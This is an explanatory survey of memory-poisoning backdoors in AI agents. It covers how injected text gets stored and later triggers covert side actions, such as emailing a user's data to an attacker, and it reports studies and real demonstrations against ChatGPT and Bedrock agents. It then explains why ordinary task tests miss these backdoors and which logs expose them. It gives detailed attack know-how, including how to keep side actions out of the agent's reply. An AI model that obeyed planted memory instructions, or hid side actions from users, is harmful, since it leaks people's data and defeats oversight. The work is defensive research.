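# Hidden backdoors in the memory of AI agents: why ordinary metrics miss them and how to detect them

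## Agent memory and how a stored note becomes a backdoor

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it gives a final response. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes that carries information from one session to the next. In a memory poisoning attack, the attacker gets a false note into this store, and the note changes what the agent does in a later session, perhaps weeks afterwards and in a conversation the attacker has no part in. If the note takes effect only under a condition the attacker chose, it works as a backdoor. The agent behaves normally until the condition arises, and then does something harmful.

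### The agent loop and the life of a memory entry

A language model only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software that can act on that text. The software puts the user's request into the model's input, and the model may respond with a tool call, a request to run an outside program, such as one that searches a mailbox or sends an email. The software runs the program, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final response instead of another tool call. An email assistant asked what the accountant wanted might search the mailbox, open two messages and reply in three sentences. The user often sees only those three sentences. The full sequence of reasoning, tool calls and results behind the reply is called the session's trajectory.

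When the session ends, the model keeps nothing of it, because ordinary use does not change its weights (the numbers that training has fixed). Memory fills the gap. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark that traces hostile text through agents' memory, describe the cycle with two functions. Before session $t$, a retrieval function picks out what seems relevant to the user's request $x_t$ from the memory as the previous session left it:

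$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The software puts the retrieved text $c_t$ into the model's input next to the request. After the session, an update function builds the new state of the memory from the old state and the session's trajectory $\tau_t$:

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

The weakness is in the second formula. The trajectory includes the tool results, which contain the text of every email and web page the agent opened. The software therefore makes memory entries partly from text that strangers wrote.

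An entry therefore goes through five steps: the software writes it, the store keeps it, a later session retrieves it, the software places it in the model's input, and the agent acts on it. An attack has to survive every step, and Yang and colleagues measured how often it does. In each of 93 runs of 3 to 35 sessions, they added one piece of hostile text to one tool result in the first session, then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks. The agent ran on GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, with each of five open-source memory systems in turn. The table gives the results for text not tuned to the memory system.

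| Memory system | Runs in which the text entered memory in some form | Later sessions that retrieved it | Later sessions in which the agent did what the attacker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% |

The memory systems usually stored the hostile text. Only Mem0, which uses a model to reduce each session to facts, lost it with any frequency. Retrieval varied far more. In one Graphiti run, the store held the text word for word, but the search returned only short statements of fact that left it out. Even after the text was retrieved, the agent complied in only about a quarter of cases with four of the systems and in 14% with Mem0.

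An attacker can raise these rates by putting more work into the text. When Yang and colleagues refined it automatically for each memory system, the rates in the last column rose to between 9% and 46%. The attack worked less often when memory already held about 50 harmless conversations and tasks from four fields were mixed together. Under those conditions, it succeeded in at most 5.3% of later sessions on any system, and in none on Letta. Even so, 45% of those runs with Memora contained at least one later session in which the attack worked. The figures count every success, whether or not the user could have noticed it, so they measure persistence, not concealment.

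The cycle can also turn one hostile entry into several. When an agent retrieves the entry and acts on it, the resulting trajectory goes through the update function too, which can store new entries derived from the original. Yang and colleagues found such entries in all five systems, mostly alongside the original.

### Kinds of memory

The design of the memory determines what an entry looks like and who can see it. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026), a study of dormant attacks on an email assistant, compares four common designs.

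The simplest form of agent memory is the full conversation history. The software keeps earlier conversation in the model's input and cuts the oldest part when the input is full. There is no separate store, so a poisoned entry is an old passage that has not yet been cut.

Another design splits past conversation into chunks (512 characters each in Piet and colleagues' setup) and computes for each chunk a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For every new message, the software finds the chunks closest in meaning, the top eight in this setup, and adds them to the input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. If a hostile chunk mentions tax, the search will tend to retrieve it when the user writes about tax, so the attacker has less need to control when it appears.

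An explicit list is closer to what people imagine an assistant's memory to be. The agent adds items with a memory tool, typically when the user asks it to remember something. At every turn, the software copies the whole list into the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the model's input). Users can open and read such a list, which Piet and colleagues compare to ChatGPT's saved memories. They point out that chunk stores give users no comparable view.

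In a memory of extracted facts, a separate model reads each turn of the conversation and summarises it in short statements, merging them with older ones and resolving contradictions. The system retrieves the ten facts closest to each new message. A stored fact may share almost no wording with the email it came from.

Some products store summaries instead. One is Amazon's service for building agents, Bedrock Agents, which *When AI Remembers Too Much* examined in October 2025. The article is by Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. At the end of each session, a model summarises the user's goals and the agent's actions, and the service adds the summary to the agent's instructions in later sessions. Developers can set the service to keep summaries for up to 365 days.

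In all these designs, retrieval is implicit, meaning that the surrounding software brings the entry back without a tool call by the agent. In explicit retrieval, the agent fetches the entry with a tool call, which appears in the tool-call log. The agent writes to the explicit list with a tool call, but despite the list's name, the software reads it back implicitly. The tool-call log from such an agent can show a harmful email being sent but no sign of the note that caused it.

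### From a stored note to a backdoor

In this invented example, an email assistant handles 10,000 sessions a month, all drawing on one memory. An outsider sends a message to a mailbox the assistant serves. The assistant opens the message while summarising the day's email, and the memory software saves an instruction from it as if it were a user's preference. The saved instruction is a poisoned entry, a memory entry that an attacker planted to change the assistant's later behaviour. It takes effect only when the user discusses tax, which happens in 1 session in 2,000, or 5 a month. Tax is the trigger, the condition that activates the backdoor. In those 5 sessions the assistant handles the tax question properly but also sends the user's message to the outsider. This is a side action, a tool call that serves the attacker and that the user did not ask for. If the final response does not reveal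 the side action, the attack is a covert success.

The attacker uses indirect prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that the agent reads, which the model then follows as if they came from its user. Without memory, the damage normally stays within the session. Yang and colleagues describe an email that presents the forwarding of invoices as the user's own wish. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the supposed wish and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left the model's input. David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia makes the same distinction in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), saying that memory poisoning targets "what the assistant is allowed to remember afterwards".

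Many defences against prompt injection inspect tool results, because that is where untrusted text arrives. A poisoned entry not only persists but also reaches later sessions from the agent's own memory. Piet and colleagues note that it typically enters through the system prompt, which developers train models to trust highly, so it bypasses defences built for tool results. Timing also favours the attacker, because an injection in a single session can only exploit what the user is doing then, while the entry in the example can stay dormant until a user types in an income and a bank balance.

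A backdoor can also sit in the model's weights, if an attacker has tampered with the training data or process. From outside, it can look the same as a backdoor in memory, because in both cases the agent behaves well until the trigger appears, but the fix is different. Deleting the poisoned entry and all its copies removes the tax backdoor, but would not remove one in the weights. Replacing the model leaves a poisoned entry in place, and there is some evidence that it may not weaken the entry's effect either. Yang and colleagues took hostile text they had refined against GPT-5.6-Luna and planted it in agents built on GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and GLM-5.3-Flash. The text had strong effects on those agents too, though how strong varied with the memory system.

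### Who the attacker may be

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) sorts attacks by the access the attacker needs: writing to the memory store, sending the agent queries, or only influencing what the agent reads.

An attacker who can write directly to the memory store has the easiest task, because the text doesn't have to pass through a model first. Piet and colleagues cite AgentPoison, a 2024 attack of this kind that succeeded in over 80% of attempts with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned, but they exclude such attackers from their own study as less realistic. That judgement is reasonable when only the owner's software can reach the store, but permissions are often looser. Unit 42 found that a starter toolkit for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, created a role by default that posed a significant security risk because it could access data across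 agents, including memory. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, a vendor's summary of the finding, reports that one compromised agent could write to the memory of every other agent in the same account, and that Amazon described the behaviour as working as designed but unfit for production.

An ordinary user cannot access the memory store directly but can talk to the agent, which writes to it. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) assumes an attacker who has a normal account, sends as many queries as the rate limits allow, and leaves behind records that later influence a different, legitimate user. This requires a memory shared by several users. The best-known attack of this kind is MINJA, presented in 2025. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (August 2026), it placed its records in over 95%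 of attempts and then achieved its aim in over 70%, on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. All three are small or old models by late 2026, and TechRadar also cites later work cautioning that MINJA's test conditions were idealised.

The outsider has neither access nor an account, and can only put text where the agent will come across it. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) defines this attacker strictly, as someone who cannot see the model's weights, the system prompt, the retrieval mechanism or the contents of the memory, and who takes no part in the later session. Such an attacker can still plant text in a web page, a shared document, an email or a code repository. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) assumes a similar outsider and sets two conditions for the attack. During its normal work, the agent must write to memory, and the attacker must control what it writes.

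Studies make different assumptions about how much an outside attacker knows. Piet and colleagues assume the attacker knows the system prompt, the type of memory and the tools, because anyone can build a copy of a public agent and probe it. This makes their attacker stronger than the one in *Hidden in Memory*, so success rates from the two settings are not directly comparable. Even this attacker cannot tell whether the agent read the message or saved anything from it until stolen data arrives.

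For the invented email assistant, the outsider is the attacker to plan for first, because anyone in the world can send it an email.

### Demonstrations against deployed products

OpenAI introduced memory for ChatGPT in February 2024 and rolled it out widely that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). By May, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported to OpenAI that a web page could plant false memories in ChatGPT. OpenAI closed the ticket, treating the problem as a model safety issue rather than a security one. In June he reported a complete attack, which he describes in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* on his blog, Embrace The Red. A user of ChatGPT's macOS app opened an untrusted page or document, and an instruction from it was stored in memory. From then on, the app sent the attacker the user's messages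 and ChatGPT's answers from every conversation.

The app leaked conversations by loading an invisible image from the attacker's server and including the conversation in the request. Rehberger had reported this method in April 2023, and OpenAI had blocked it in the web version that December but not in its other apps. OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September 2024 with version 1.2024.247. The fix stopped the leak, but according to Embrace The Red, an untrusted website could still store arbitrary memories.

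This attack was cruder than the one on the invented assistant in two ways. It had no trigger, so it was active in every conversation, and it leaked data through the display of the answer rather than through a tool call.

Unit 42 came closer to a true side action in its demonstration on Amazon Bedrock Agents. The researchers built a travel assistant on Amazon Nova Premier v1, with the service's standard prompts and its memory switched on. A user gave the assistant the address of a web page about national parks. The answer looked normal because the page's hidden text targeted the step that summarises the session, not the conversation. The summary then carried the attacker's instruction into memory. Some days later the same user booked a trip. The assistant made the booking correctly, and in the same session it used its web-reading tool to send the booking details to an outside server. The user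 saw only a confirmation, but the agent's plan and tool calls clearly showed the extra step.

Unit 42 stresses that this was not a flaw in Amazon's platform. The researchers had left Bedrock Guardrails, an optional filter, switched off. Amazon says the filter's policy against prompt attacks gives effective protection, and Unit 42 agrees that the filter and the service's standard check on incoming requests can mitigate this attack. Unit 42 reports no success rate with or without the filter, so the demonstration shows that the full attack chain can work on a commercial service configured with minimal protection, but not how often it works.

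### Evidence of real use

The clearest evidence that anyone outside research tries to write to the memory of other people's assistants comes from Microsoft (2026). In February, its security researchers reported finding 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic. The links sat behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asked for the summary but also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted or preferred source. Every case involved a real business promoting itself, using freely available tools made for the purpose.

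This warning concerns prompts that tried to bias an assistant's later recommendations. None of the prompts Microsoft describes told an assistant to send data anywhere or to use a tool behind the user's back. Microsoft counted attempts, and it says that their effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, it says, it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in its own Copilot. The finding still matters to a defender because an attempt takes little effort, and because the planted text reached the assistant as part of the user's own request, which a filter on emails and web pages would not check.

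Criminals have attacked the files that configure coding agents. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (October 2026) reports that the firm Forever Security found a planted instruction file on a customer's machine. The file, disguised as engineering notes, instructed the coding agent to install malware and hand over session tokens. The firm says it intervened before any meaningful damage. Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools* describes a worm that added rogue tool servers to the settings of AI assistants. Unit 42 found another worm, ChainDrop, that persists through developer and AI coding tools, and detected it running in 10 separate environments. In *Your AI agent’s config is now the payload* (2026), the security vendor Tenable treats such worms as a new class.

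These attacks resemble memory poisoning in that something planted once can influence an agent repeatedly. But here malware or a browser download puts a file or a setting on the machine, so the attacker does not have to get an agent to save a note. The attacks are stronger evidence that attackers have the motive and skill for memory poisoning than that they have carried it out.

A limited search found no confirmed case of a poisoned memory entry causing a covert side action against a real user. In November 2026, O'Flaherty still presented memory poisoning as something researchers were warning about. But the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that no such attacks have happened, because the victim of a successful covert attack gets a correct answer and has no reason to report anything.

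## How an agent can answer normally and hide a side action

Four properties together hide the invented tax backdoor from the user. The poisoned entry is inactive until a user mentions tax, and ordinary requests rarely bring it into the model's input. The extra email does not make the answer to the tax question worse, and the answer does not mention the email. Each property still leaves a trace in the system, which an operator can find if the software keeps it.

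### Hidden from the user but not from the log

*Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026), a study of prompt injection published in August, includes several traces from simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. In one, a user asked an agent built on Qwen3-235B for the total spending in March 2022. The agent fetched the transactions, sent a payment to an account the user had never mentioned, and replied with the total without mentioning the payment. The log of tool calls showed the payment as one of its two entries.

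Users rarely see that log. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, point out that personal agents such as OpenClaw hide reasoning and tool calls by default, and that developers treat leaks of this material into the chat as a bug. Some products offer a setting that displays tool activity, but an agent that runs day and night produces more of it than anyone can follow. Users also seldom open the agent's memory, which may be stored in files on a server or in a database.

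Users see everything the agent writes to them, and agents tend to announce what they are doing, so an attacker can't count on the agent staying silent. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent stores the false entry, the visible reply doesn't reveal this, and the entry changes behaviour in a later session. In 56 test cases, their attack met all three conditions 87.5% of the time on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and 71.4% of the time on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and Sonnet 4.6. They measured whether the agent stayed silent about storing the entry, not about the later side action, which a user can also miss.

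Many personal agents also work in the background on a schedule and message the user only when a preset condition is met, such as a share price crossing a threshold, so some sessions have no reply to inspect. A side action in such a session may leave nothing in the chat, while the tool-call log looks the same as for any other session.

### The entry is inactive without its trigger

The best measurements of a dormant entry come from Piet and colleagues, who built a simulated email assistant with six tools for reading and sending mail. The assistant read one malicious email, then went through up to 100 harmless sessions before a user raised one of five sensitive topics: finance, health, legal matters, tax or identity. The attack succeeded if the assistant emailed the user's information to the attacker.

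For each topic and type of memory, an automated search tuned the malicious email on one practice case. Piet and colleagues then tried the best version on four new cases with different wording and names, making 20 cases per condition across the five topics. The table shows success rates after 100 harmless sessions, without any of the four defences the study also tested.

| Memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, with emails tuned on GPT-5-mini |
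|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Explicit list | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Extracted facts (Mem0) | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| Chunks found by meaning | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Full conversation history | 100% | 60% | 35% |

The first row shows that the attack depended almost entirely on memory. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the success rate was high immediately after the poisoning and stayed high up to 100 sessions later, so the attacker lost little by waiting.

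The exact percentages are less reliable. A rate of 85% means 17 cases out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate from about 64% to 95%. Even that range is too narrow, because the four cases on each topic shared one malicious email and were not independent. The order of the harmless sessions also affected the results. When Piet and colleagues shuffled the 100 conversations and repeated the test 20 times, the attack on the full history reached 100% in 14 repetitions and did substantially worse in the other six. The standard deviation was 33 percentage points for the full history and 43 for chunks. The results show that a dormant entry can survive 100 sessions and then work reliably, but they are too imprecise to rank the memory types by vulnerability.

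Anyone who watches only what the agent does will miss the entry while it is dormant, but it remains in the store, along with any record of the session in which the agent opened the email. With an explicit list, the software also copies the dormant text into the model's input at every turn, so an operator who keeps full model inputs would have the text on file from 100 sessions before it did any harm.

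### Ordinary requests seldom retrieve the entry

When the software searches memory by meaning, an entry about tax should come up mainly when the user writes about tax. In other sessions, the entry should usually stay out of the model's input, so it can't cause odd behaviour that someone might notice.

This concealment depends on the design of the memory and the wording of the entry. An explicit list provides no concealment, so only the trigger requirement keeps the entry inactive. Searchable stores are not always selective either. In Yang and colleagues' runs, the agent often retrieved the hostile text during ordinary tasks.

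An attack can also fail at retrieval. *MemPoison* (2026), a test of ten agents, included attacks that spread the hostile content over several records, each plausible by itself, and these often worked only if the search returned the records together. Stores that kept text in intact chunks were the most vulnerable. Stores of extracted facts were less vulnerable because splitting the text diluted the hostile part. The GPT-5 results in the table fit this pattern. Emails tuned on GPT-5-mini still worked in 70% of cases with chunks and in none with extracted facts. But when the attacker had tuned the email to the model in use, it worked in 80% to 85% of cases against the same kind of fact store. Extracting facts therefore offers much less protection against an attacker who has tested the attack on a copy of the agent than against one who hasn't.

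A record of which memory entries the software placed in the model's input, and when, can reveal the entry behind a side action. Implicit retrieval leaves no tool call, so this record exists only if the memory software keeps it. When it does, the entry's rarity, which had helped hide it, makes it easier to find. For example, an entry is easy to pick out if it appears in only five sessions a month and the agent emailed the same unfamiliar address in all five.

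### False records of past success

Some agents store records of finished tasks, each pairing a request with the steps that solved it. When a similar request arrives, the software retrieves the closest records and gives them to the model as worked examples. This helps because language models tend to continue the pattern of the examples in their input. For the same reason, a poisoned entry can work by describing a successful task that includes an unsafe step. A filter that looks for instructions addressed to the agent may miss such an entry because it doesn't need to contain any.

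Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, tried this on DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent from the open-source MetaGPT project, running on GPT-4o. The memory held 100 sound records and 10 false ones, which presented shortcuts such as skipping data checks or uploading files to an outside server as validated practice. For each request, the software retrieved the three closest records by shared words and the three closest by meaning, then merged the two sets. Over 12 ordinary requests, it retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (47.9%) were false, although false records made up only 9% of the memory.

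The experiment counted retrieved records, not unsafe actions, so it does not show how often the agent followed the false records. The setting also favoured the attacker. The agent ran code from a document the attacker had written, and that code built the whole store, including the sound records. In a memory built up over months of real work, the agent would be retrieving from a different mix of records. Srivastava and He note that their seed set is small and handmade, and that their attacker knows which files the agent will read.

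MemoryGraft uses no trigger, so its records are not backdoors in the strict sense. The agent retrieved them for everyday requests, so an attacker who works this way cannot rely on rare retrieval to hide them. But some of the harm looks like normal work on the task. If the agent skips a check because an earlier job supposedly succeeded without one, the log will be missing that check rather than showing a foreign tool call. To find the cause, the operator has to compare the steps the agent took with the steps the task required, then look at which records the model was given as examples.

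### The user's task still gets done

An attack that spoiled the user's task would soon draw complaints, so Piet and colleagues scored the user's tasks in the same runs in which the attack tried to steal data. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent scored 90% with the full conversation history, where the attack always succeeded, and 90% with no memory, where it almost never did. The score was also 90% with chunks and with extracted facts, but 77.5% with the explicit list. For three of the four memory types, nobody could have told from the task score whether the data had been stolen.

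However, a side action can disrupt the user's task. Lee and colleagues tested single-session attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark that pairs ordinary user requests with injected ones, and all of the attacks lowered the task score. Under the existing attack that stayed hidden most often, Qwen3-235B completed 55.22% of the user's tasks, down from 89.69% without an attack, and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 39.73%, down from 73.20%. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent carrying out the injected task, which can get in the way of the user's.

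Several differences could explain the contrast. Gemini 3.1 Pro is newer and more capable than either of those two models. The injected text in AgentDojo also interrupts a task already under way and may need several more tool calls, whereas the users in Piet and colleagues' test mostly wanted advice, and the theft took one email. Neither study separates these possible causes. On the present evidence, an agent is most likely to still complete the user's task properly when its model is capable and the side action is small.

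This property leaves the most direct trace of the four because the agent has to carry out the side action. The tool-call log shows the email's recipient and contents. The mail system also keeps a record, often including a copy in the user's sent messages.

### The final response does not mention the side action

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which counts the runs in which the agent carried out the injected task. Lee and colleagues split that rate by what the user could have noticed. For run $i$ of $n$, let $s_i = 1$ if the agent carried out the injected task, and let $a_i = 1$ if the final response reveals it. The opposite of a covert success is an overt one, which the response reveals:

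$$\text{CSR} = \frac{|\{i : s_i = 1,\ a_i = 0\}|}{n} \qquad \text{OSR} = \frac{|\{i : s_i = 1,\ a_i = 1\}|}{n}$$

The attack success rate is the sum of the covert success rate (CSR) and the overt success rate (OSR). In one overt case, an agent running on LLaMA-3.3-70B changed the user's password, told the user it had done so, and then answered a question about spending.

GPT-4o judged whether each response revealed the attack. It looked for names or accounts that only the attacker had introduced, actions outside the user's request, and mentions of an extra step. On a sample of 500 successful attacks, GPT-4o labelled 198 as covert, a second model labelled 214, and human reviewers labelled 201. These totals are close enough that the choice of judge should not matter much.

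An attack that succeeds more often isn't necessarily covert more often. On LLaMA-3.3-70B, one existing attack succeeded in 32.14% of runs but was covert in only 2.63%, while another succeeded in 22.02% and was covert in 11.80%. An operator who knows only the attack success rate can't tell how many of the successful attacks a user would have caught.

Lee and colleagues then examined what the agents did after the side action. They took 2,087 successful runs of four existing attacks on four models (Qwen3-235B, LLaMA-3.3-70B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash), with no defence in place. In 67.70% of the covert cases, the agent returned to the user's task after the side action. In 70.92% of the overt cases, it went straight from the side action to the final response. The success rates they report for each attack and model imply that 997 of the runs were covert and 1,090 overt, which gives these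 approximate counts:

| After the side action, the agent | Covert | Overt | Share covert |
|---|---|---|---|
| returned to the user's task | 675 | 317 | 68% |
| went straight to the final response | 322 | 773 | 29% |

Agents that returned to the user's task were thus more than twice as likely to produce a covert result. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because an agent's final response tends to describe its most recent work. An agent that has just sent the attacker's email is likely to mention an email, but if it then looks up the guest list the user wanted, its response is about the guest list. The response therefore leaves out the side action even without an instruction to conceal it.

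Order can't be the whole explanation, since nearly a third of the covert cases, including the banking trace, went straight from the side action to the response. Agents also routinely leave most of their work out of their reports. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with their action logs in 5,115 sessions and found that, on average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Reports from sessions that needed human correction were only about 1.6 percentage points less complete than the others. It is therefore normal for a response to leave out a tool call, and the omission is not a sign of an attack.

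Lee and colleagues studied only single sessions without memory and agents whose reasoning is hidden from the user, so applying their result to poisoned entries is an inference. It is plausible because an agent composes its final response in the same way wherever the instruction for the side action came from. But a poisoned entry is often in the model's input before work begins, which may change when the side action happens. A tax question may also need no tools, so the assistant could send the user's message to the outsider and then answer at once. In Lee and colleagues' data, agents that answered right after the side action disclosed it more often. Unit 42's travel assistant did not mention its side action, but that was a single demonstration. Piet and colleagues counted stolen data, not what the response disclosed, so their 85% and 100% are upper limits on how often the theft succeeded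 covertly.

A hidden side action appears in the log but not in the response. However, agents also leave about nine in ten actions out of honest reports, so a search for unmentioned tool calls would flag nearly every session. It is more useful to compare each tool call with what the user asked for.

### How far the success rates carry over to real systems

Several researchers object that published success rates come from idealised settings. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) raises this objection to Zombie Agents, an earlier attack through malicious web pages. The attack needed the agent's memory to store the same text hundreds of times, so removing simple duplicates would have stopped it.

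*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, the January 2026 study in which one user of a shared agent attacks another, is the most detailed test of the objection. The agent answered clinicians' questions from electronic health records and kept earlier questions and solutions as examples. Using the MINJA method, the attacker tried to make the agent return a different patient's data whenever someone asked about a particular patient. The study repeated the attack with 50 different wordings, first against an empty memory and then against one that already held six legitimate records, four of them general health queries and two about the targeted patient.

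| Memory before the attack | Records retrieved per question | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 52.94% |
| Six legitimate records | 3 | 6.67% | 0% |
| Six legitimate records | 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
| Six legitimate records | 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

Six correct records were enough to stop most of the attacks. With GPT-4o-mini, they crowded the false records out of the search results. With Llama, the agent still accepted nearly all the false records, but the correct examples seem to have outweighed them. Retrieving more records per question made some attacks succeed again, because the larger set included the false ones. The tests in the last two rows also used four planted queries instead of two, but that change alone had no significant effect. According to the study, a hospital system with millions of records would be much harder to attack. Yang and colleagues' attack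 also weakened when memory already held harmless conversations and the tasks were varied.

The objection has some merit, since a success rate measured on an empty memory is a poor guide to the rate on one that already holds many records. But the health-record study is narrow. It used one pair of patients and two small, older models. Its software compared records with questions letter by letter, which gave genuine records that named the same patient a strong advantage over false ones that also contained a second patient's number. Few current products search memory that way. Another limitation is that the attack came through typed questions. In *MemPoison*, hostile text that arrived through tools or other agents did more damage than text from users.

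Piet and colleagues' results answer only part of the objection. Their attack survived 100 sessions on much stronger models, but those sessions avoided sensitive topics, so the memory probably held little about tax that could compete with an entry about tax. The health-record agent, by contrast, held honest records about the very patient under attack. No test here combines a current model, search by meaning and a memory full of honest entries on the trigger topic. An assistant that has served an accountancy firm for a year would have all three. An explicit list doesn't need this test, because honest entries can't crowd out a false one.

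Even a low success rate matters when an entry stays in memory. Suppose the invented tax entry worked in only 6.67% of the sessions that trigger it, the rate for GPT-4o-mini with six honest records. If there were five tax sessions a month and they were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be about 29% in the first month and 98% within a year. The sessions would not be entirely independent, because a memory that ranks the entry below better matches for one tax question will tend to do the same for the next.

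## Why tests of ordinary tasks do not reveal the backdoor

Developers usually check an agent by giving it a set of ordinary tasks and counting how many it completes correctly. After changing the model or the software, they run the tasks again and check whether the score has fallen. This score is a benign-task metric, meaning that nobody deliberately supplies a trigger during the tasks.

An agent with the invented tax backdoor can keep a good score for three reasons. The test may contain no request about tax. If it contains one or two, their effect on the average may be too small to see. Finally, the marking program may check the answer but not the tool calls, and so give full marks to a session in which the agent also emailed the user's finances to a stranger. Adding tasks makes tax more likely to come up and small changes easier to see, but it does not help if the marking ignores tool calls.

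### Tests that never meet the trigger

Suppose that a share $q$ of requests contains the trigger, and that a tester draws $n$ tasks at random from real requests. Each task misses the trigger with probability $1-q$, so all of them miss it with probability $(1-q)^n$. The chance that the test meets the trigger at least once is

$$P = 1-(1-q)^n$$

In the example, $q$ is 1/2,000, so a test of 500 tasks has a 22% chance of including at least one tax question. Raising this chance, $P$, to 95% requires $n = \ln 0.05 / \ln(1-q)$ tasks, which is close to $3/q$. For the tax backdoor, $n$ is about 5,990.

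| The trigger appears in | Chance that 500 tasks include it | Tasks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 request in 100 | 99% | 300 |
| 1 in 500 | 63% | 1,500 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 5,990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 40,000 | 1% | 120,000 |

A clean result is therefore weak evidence that the memory has not been poisoned. An operator who put the chance of poisoning at 1% before a 500-task test should still put it at about 0.8% afterwards, even if the marking would have caught every theft.

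Real tests are often less likely to reveal the backdoor than the formula predicts, because the formula assumes that every task is a new random draw. Running the same 500 tasks every night does not improve a team's chances, because repetition adds no tax questions to the list. A team that writes its tasks by hand may leave out tax questions entirely.

The attack may also fail when the trigger appears, which means fewer thefts but makes the backdoor harder to find by testing ordinary tasks. If the attack works in a share $r$ of triggered sessions, $qr$ replaces $q$ in the formula. The attack succeeded 6.67% of the time against GPT-4o-mini with six legitimate records in memory. At that rate, a test would need about 90,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one theft.

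Triggers can also be more complicated than a topic. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists several that depend on the agent's surroundings: the organisation or language it works in, text that a web page or tool returns, the tools and permissions it has, and information that builds up over several turns. Combinations of conditions quickly become too numerous to test, since even a list of 200 topics contains 19,900 pairs. If the tax entry also needed an independent condition that holds in one session in 20, $q$ would drop to 1/40,000, the last row of the table.

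Live use covers far more cases than the tests do. The example assistant handles 10,000 sessions a month, and the probability that at least one includes a tax question is 99.3%. If the backdoor works reliably, a theft will almost certainly occur within a month, and an operator who keeps and reads the right records can find it.

### Tests that start with an empty memory

All these figures apply only when the poisoned entry is present during the test. Developers often test a fresh copy of the agent, which has no memories and therefore no poisoned entry.

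Matsuoka defines a backdoor in terms of the whole system, not only the model. The definition uses a function $T$ of the current request $x$, the environment $e$ (including documents the agent retrieves), the memory $m$ and the surrounding software $h$. When $T$ equals 1, the agent acts as the attacker wants, and when $T$ equals 0, it behaves normally. For the tax backdoor, $T$ equals 1 only if the request concerns tax and the poisoned entry is in $m$. On a fresh copy of the agent, $m$ is empty, so $T$ stays at 0 and no number of test tasks can reveal the backdoor. Matsuoka also concludes that testing a model in a chat interface cannot certify how it will behave inside an agent with different surrounding software $h$.

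To study poisoning, Yang and colleagues had to build a test in which memory persists. They joined AgentDojo tasks into 31 sequences with 680 sessions in total, and the sessions in each sequence share one memory. Such a test measures how an agent handles hostile text that a researcher has planted. Operators cannot use it to find out whether a live agent's memory already contains a poisoned entry unless they load a copy of that memory into the test.

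Even then, a clean result applies only to the memory in the copy. If 1,000 users each had their own memory instead of sharing one, the operator would have to run the 5,990-task test on each memory, or about 6 million tasks in total.

### Averages that hide the damage

Suppose now that the operator does test with the live memory, and that the tasks include tax in the same proportion as real use. Let $s_0$ be the agent's average score on tax tasks without the poisoned entry and $s_1$ its score with it. If other tasks are unaffected, the overall average falls by

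$$\Delta = q\,(s_0 - s_1)$$

If every tax answer went from right to wrong, the average would fall by only 0.05 percentage points. If the agent initially got 80% of tax questions right, the average could fall by at most 0.04 points.

Luck alone moves a score much more than that. Testers commonly accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For two independent runs with true success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of tasks in each run must then be about

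$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Detecting a fall from 80% to 79% takes about 25,600 tasks per run. Detecting a fall of 0.04 percentage points takes about 16 million, or 130 years of the example assistant's traffic.

Testers need fewer tasks if they run each one twice, once with the live memory and once without it, because differences in difficulty between tasks then no longer affect the comparison. If 10% of tasks change outcome between the two runs, mostly by chance, detecting a one-point fall takes about 7,800 tasks. Detecting the 0.04-point fall still takes nearly 5 million.

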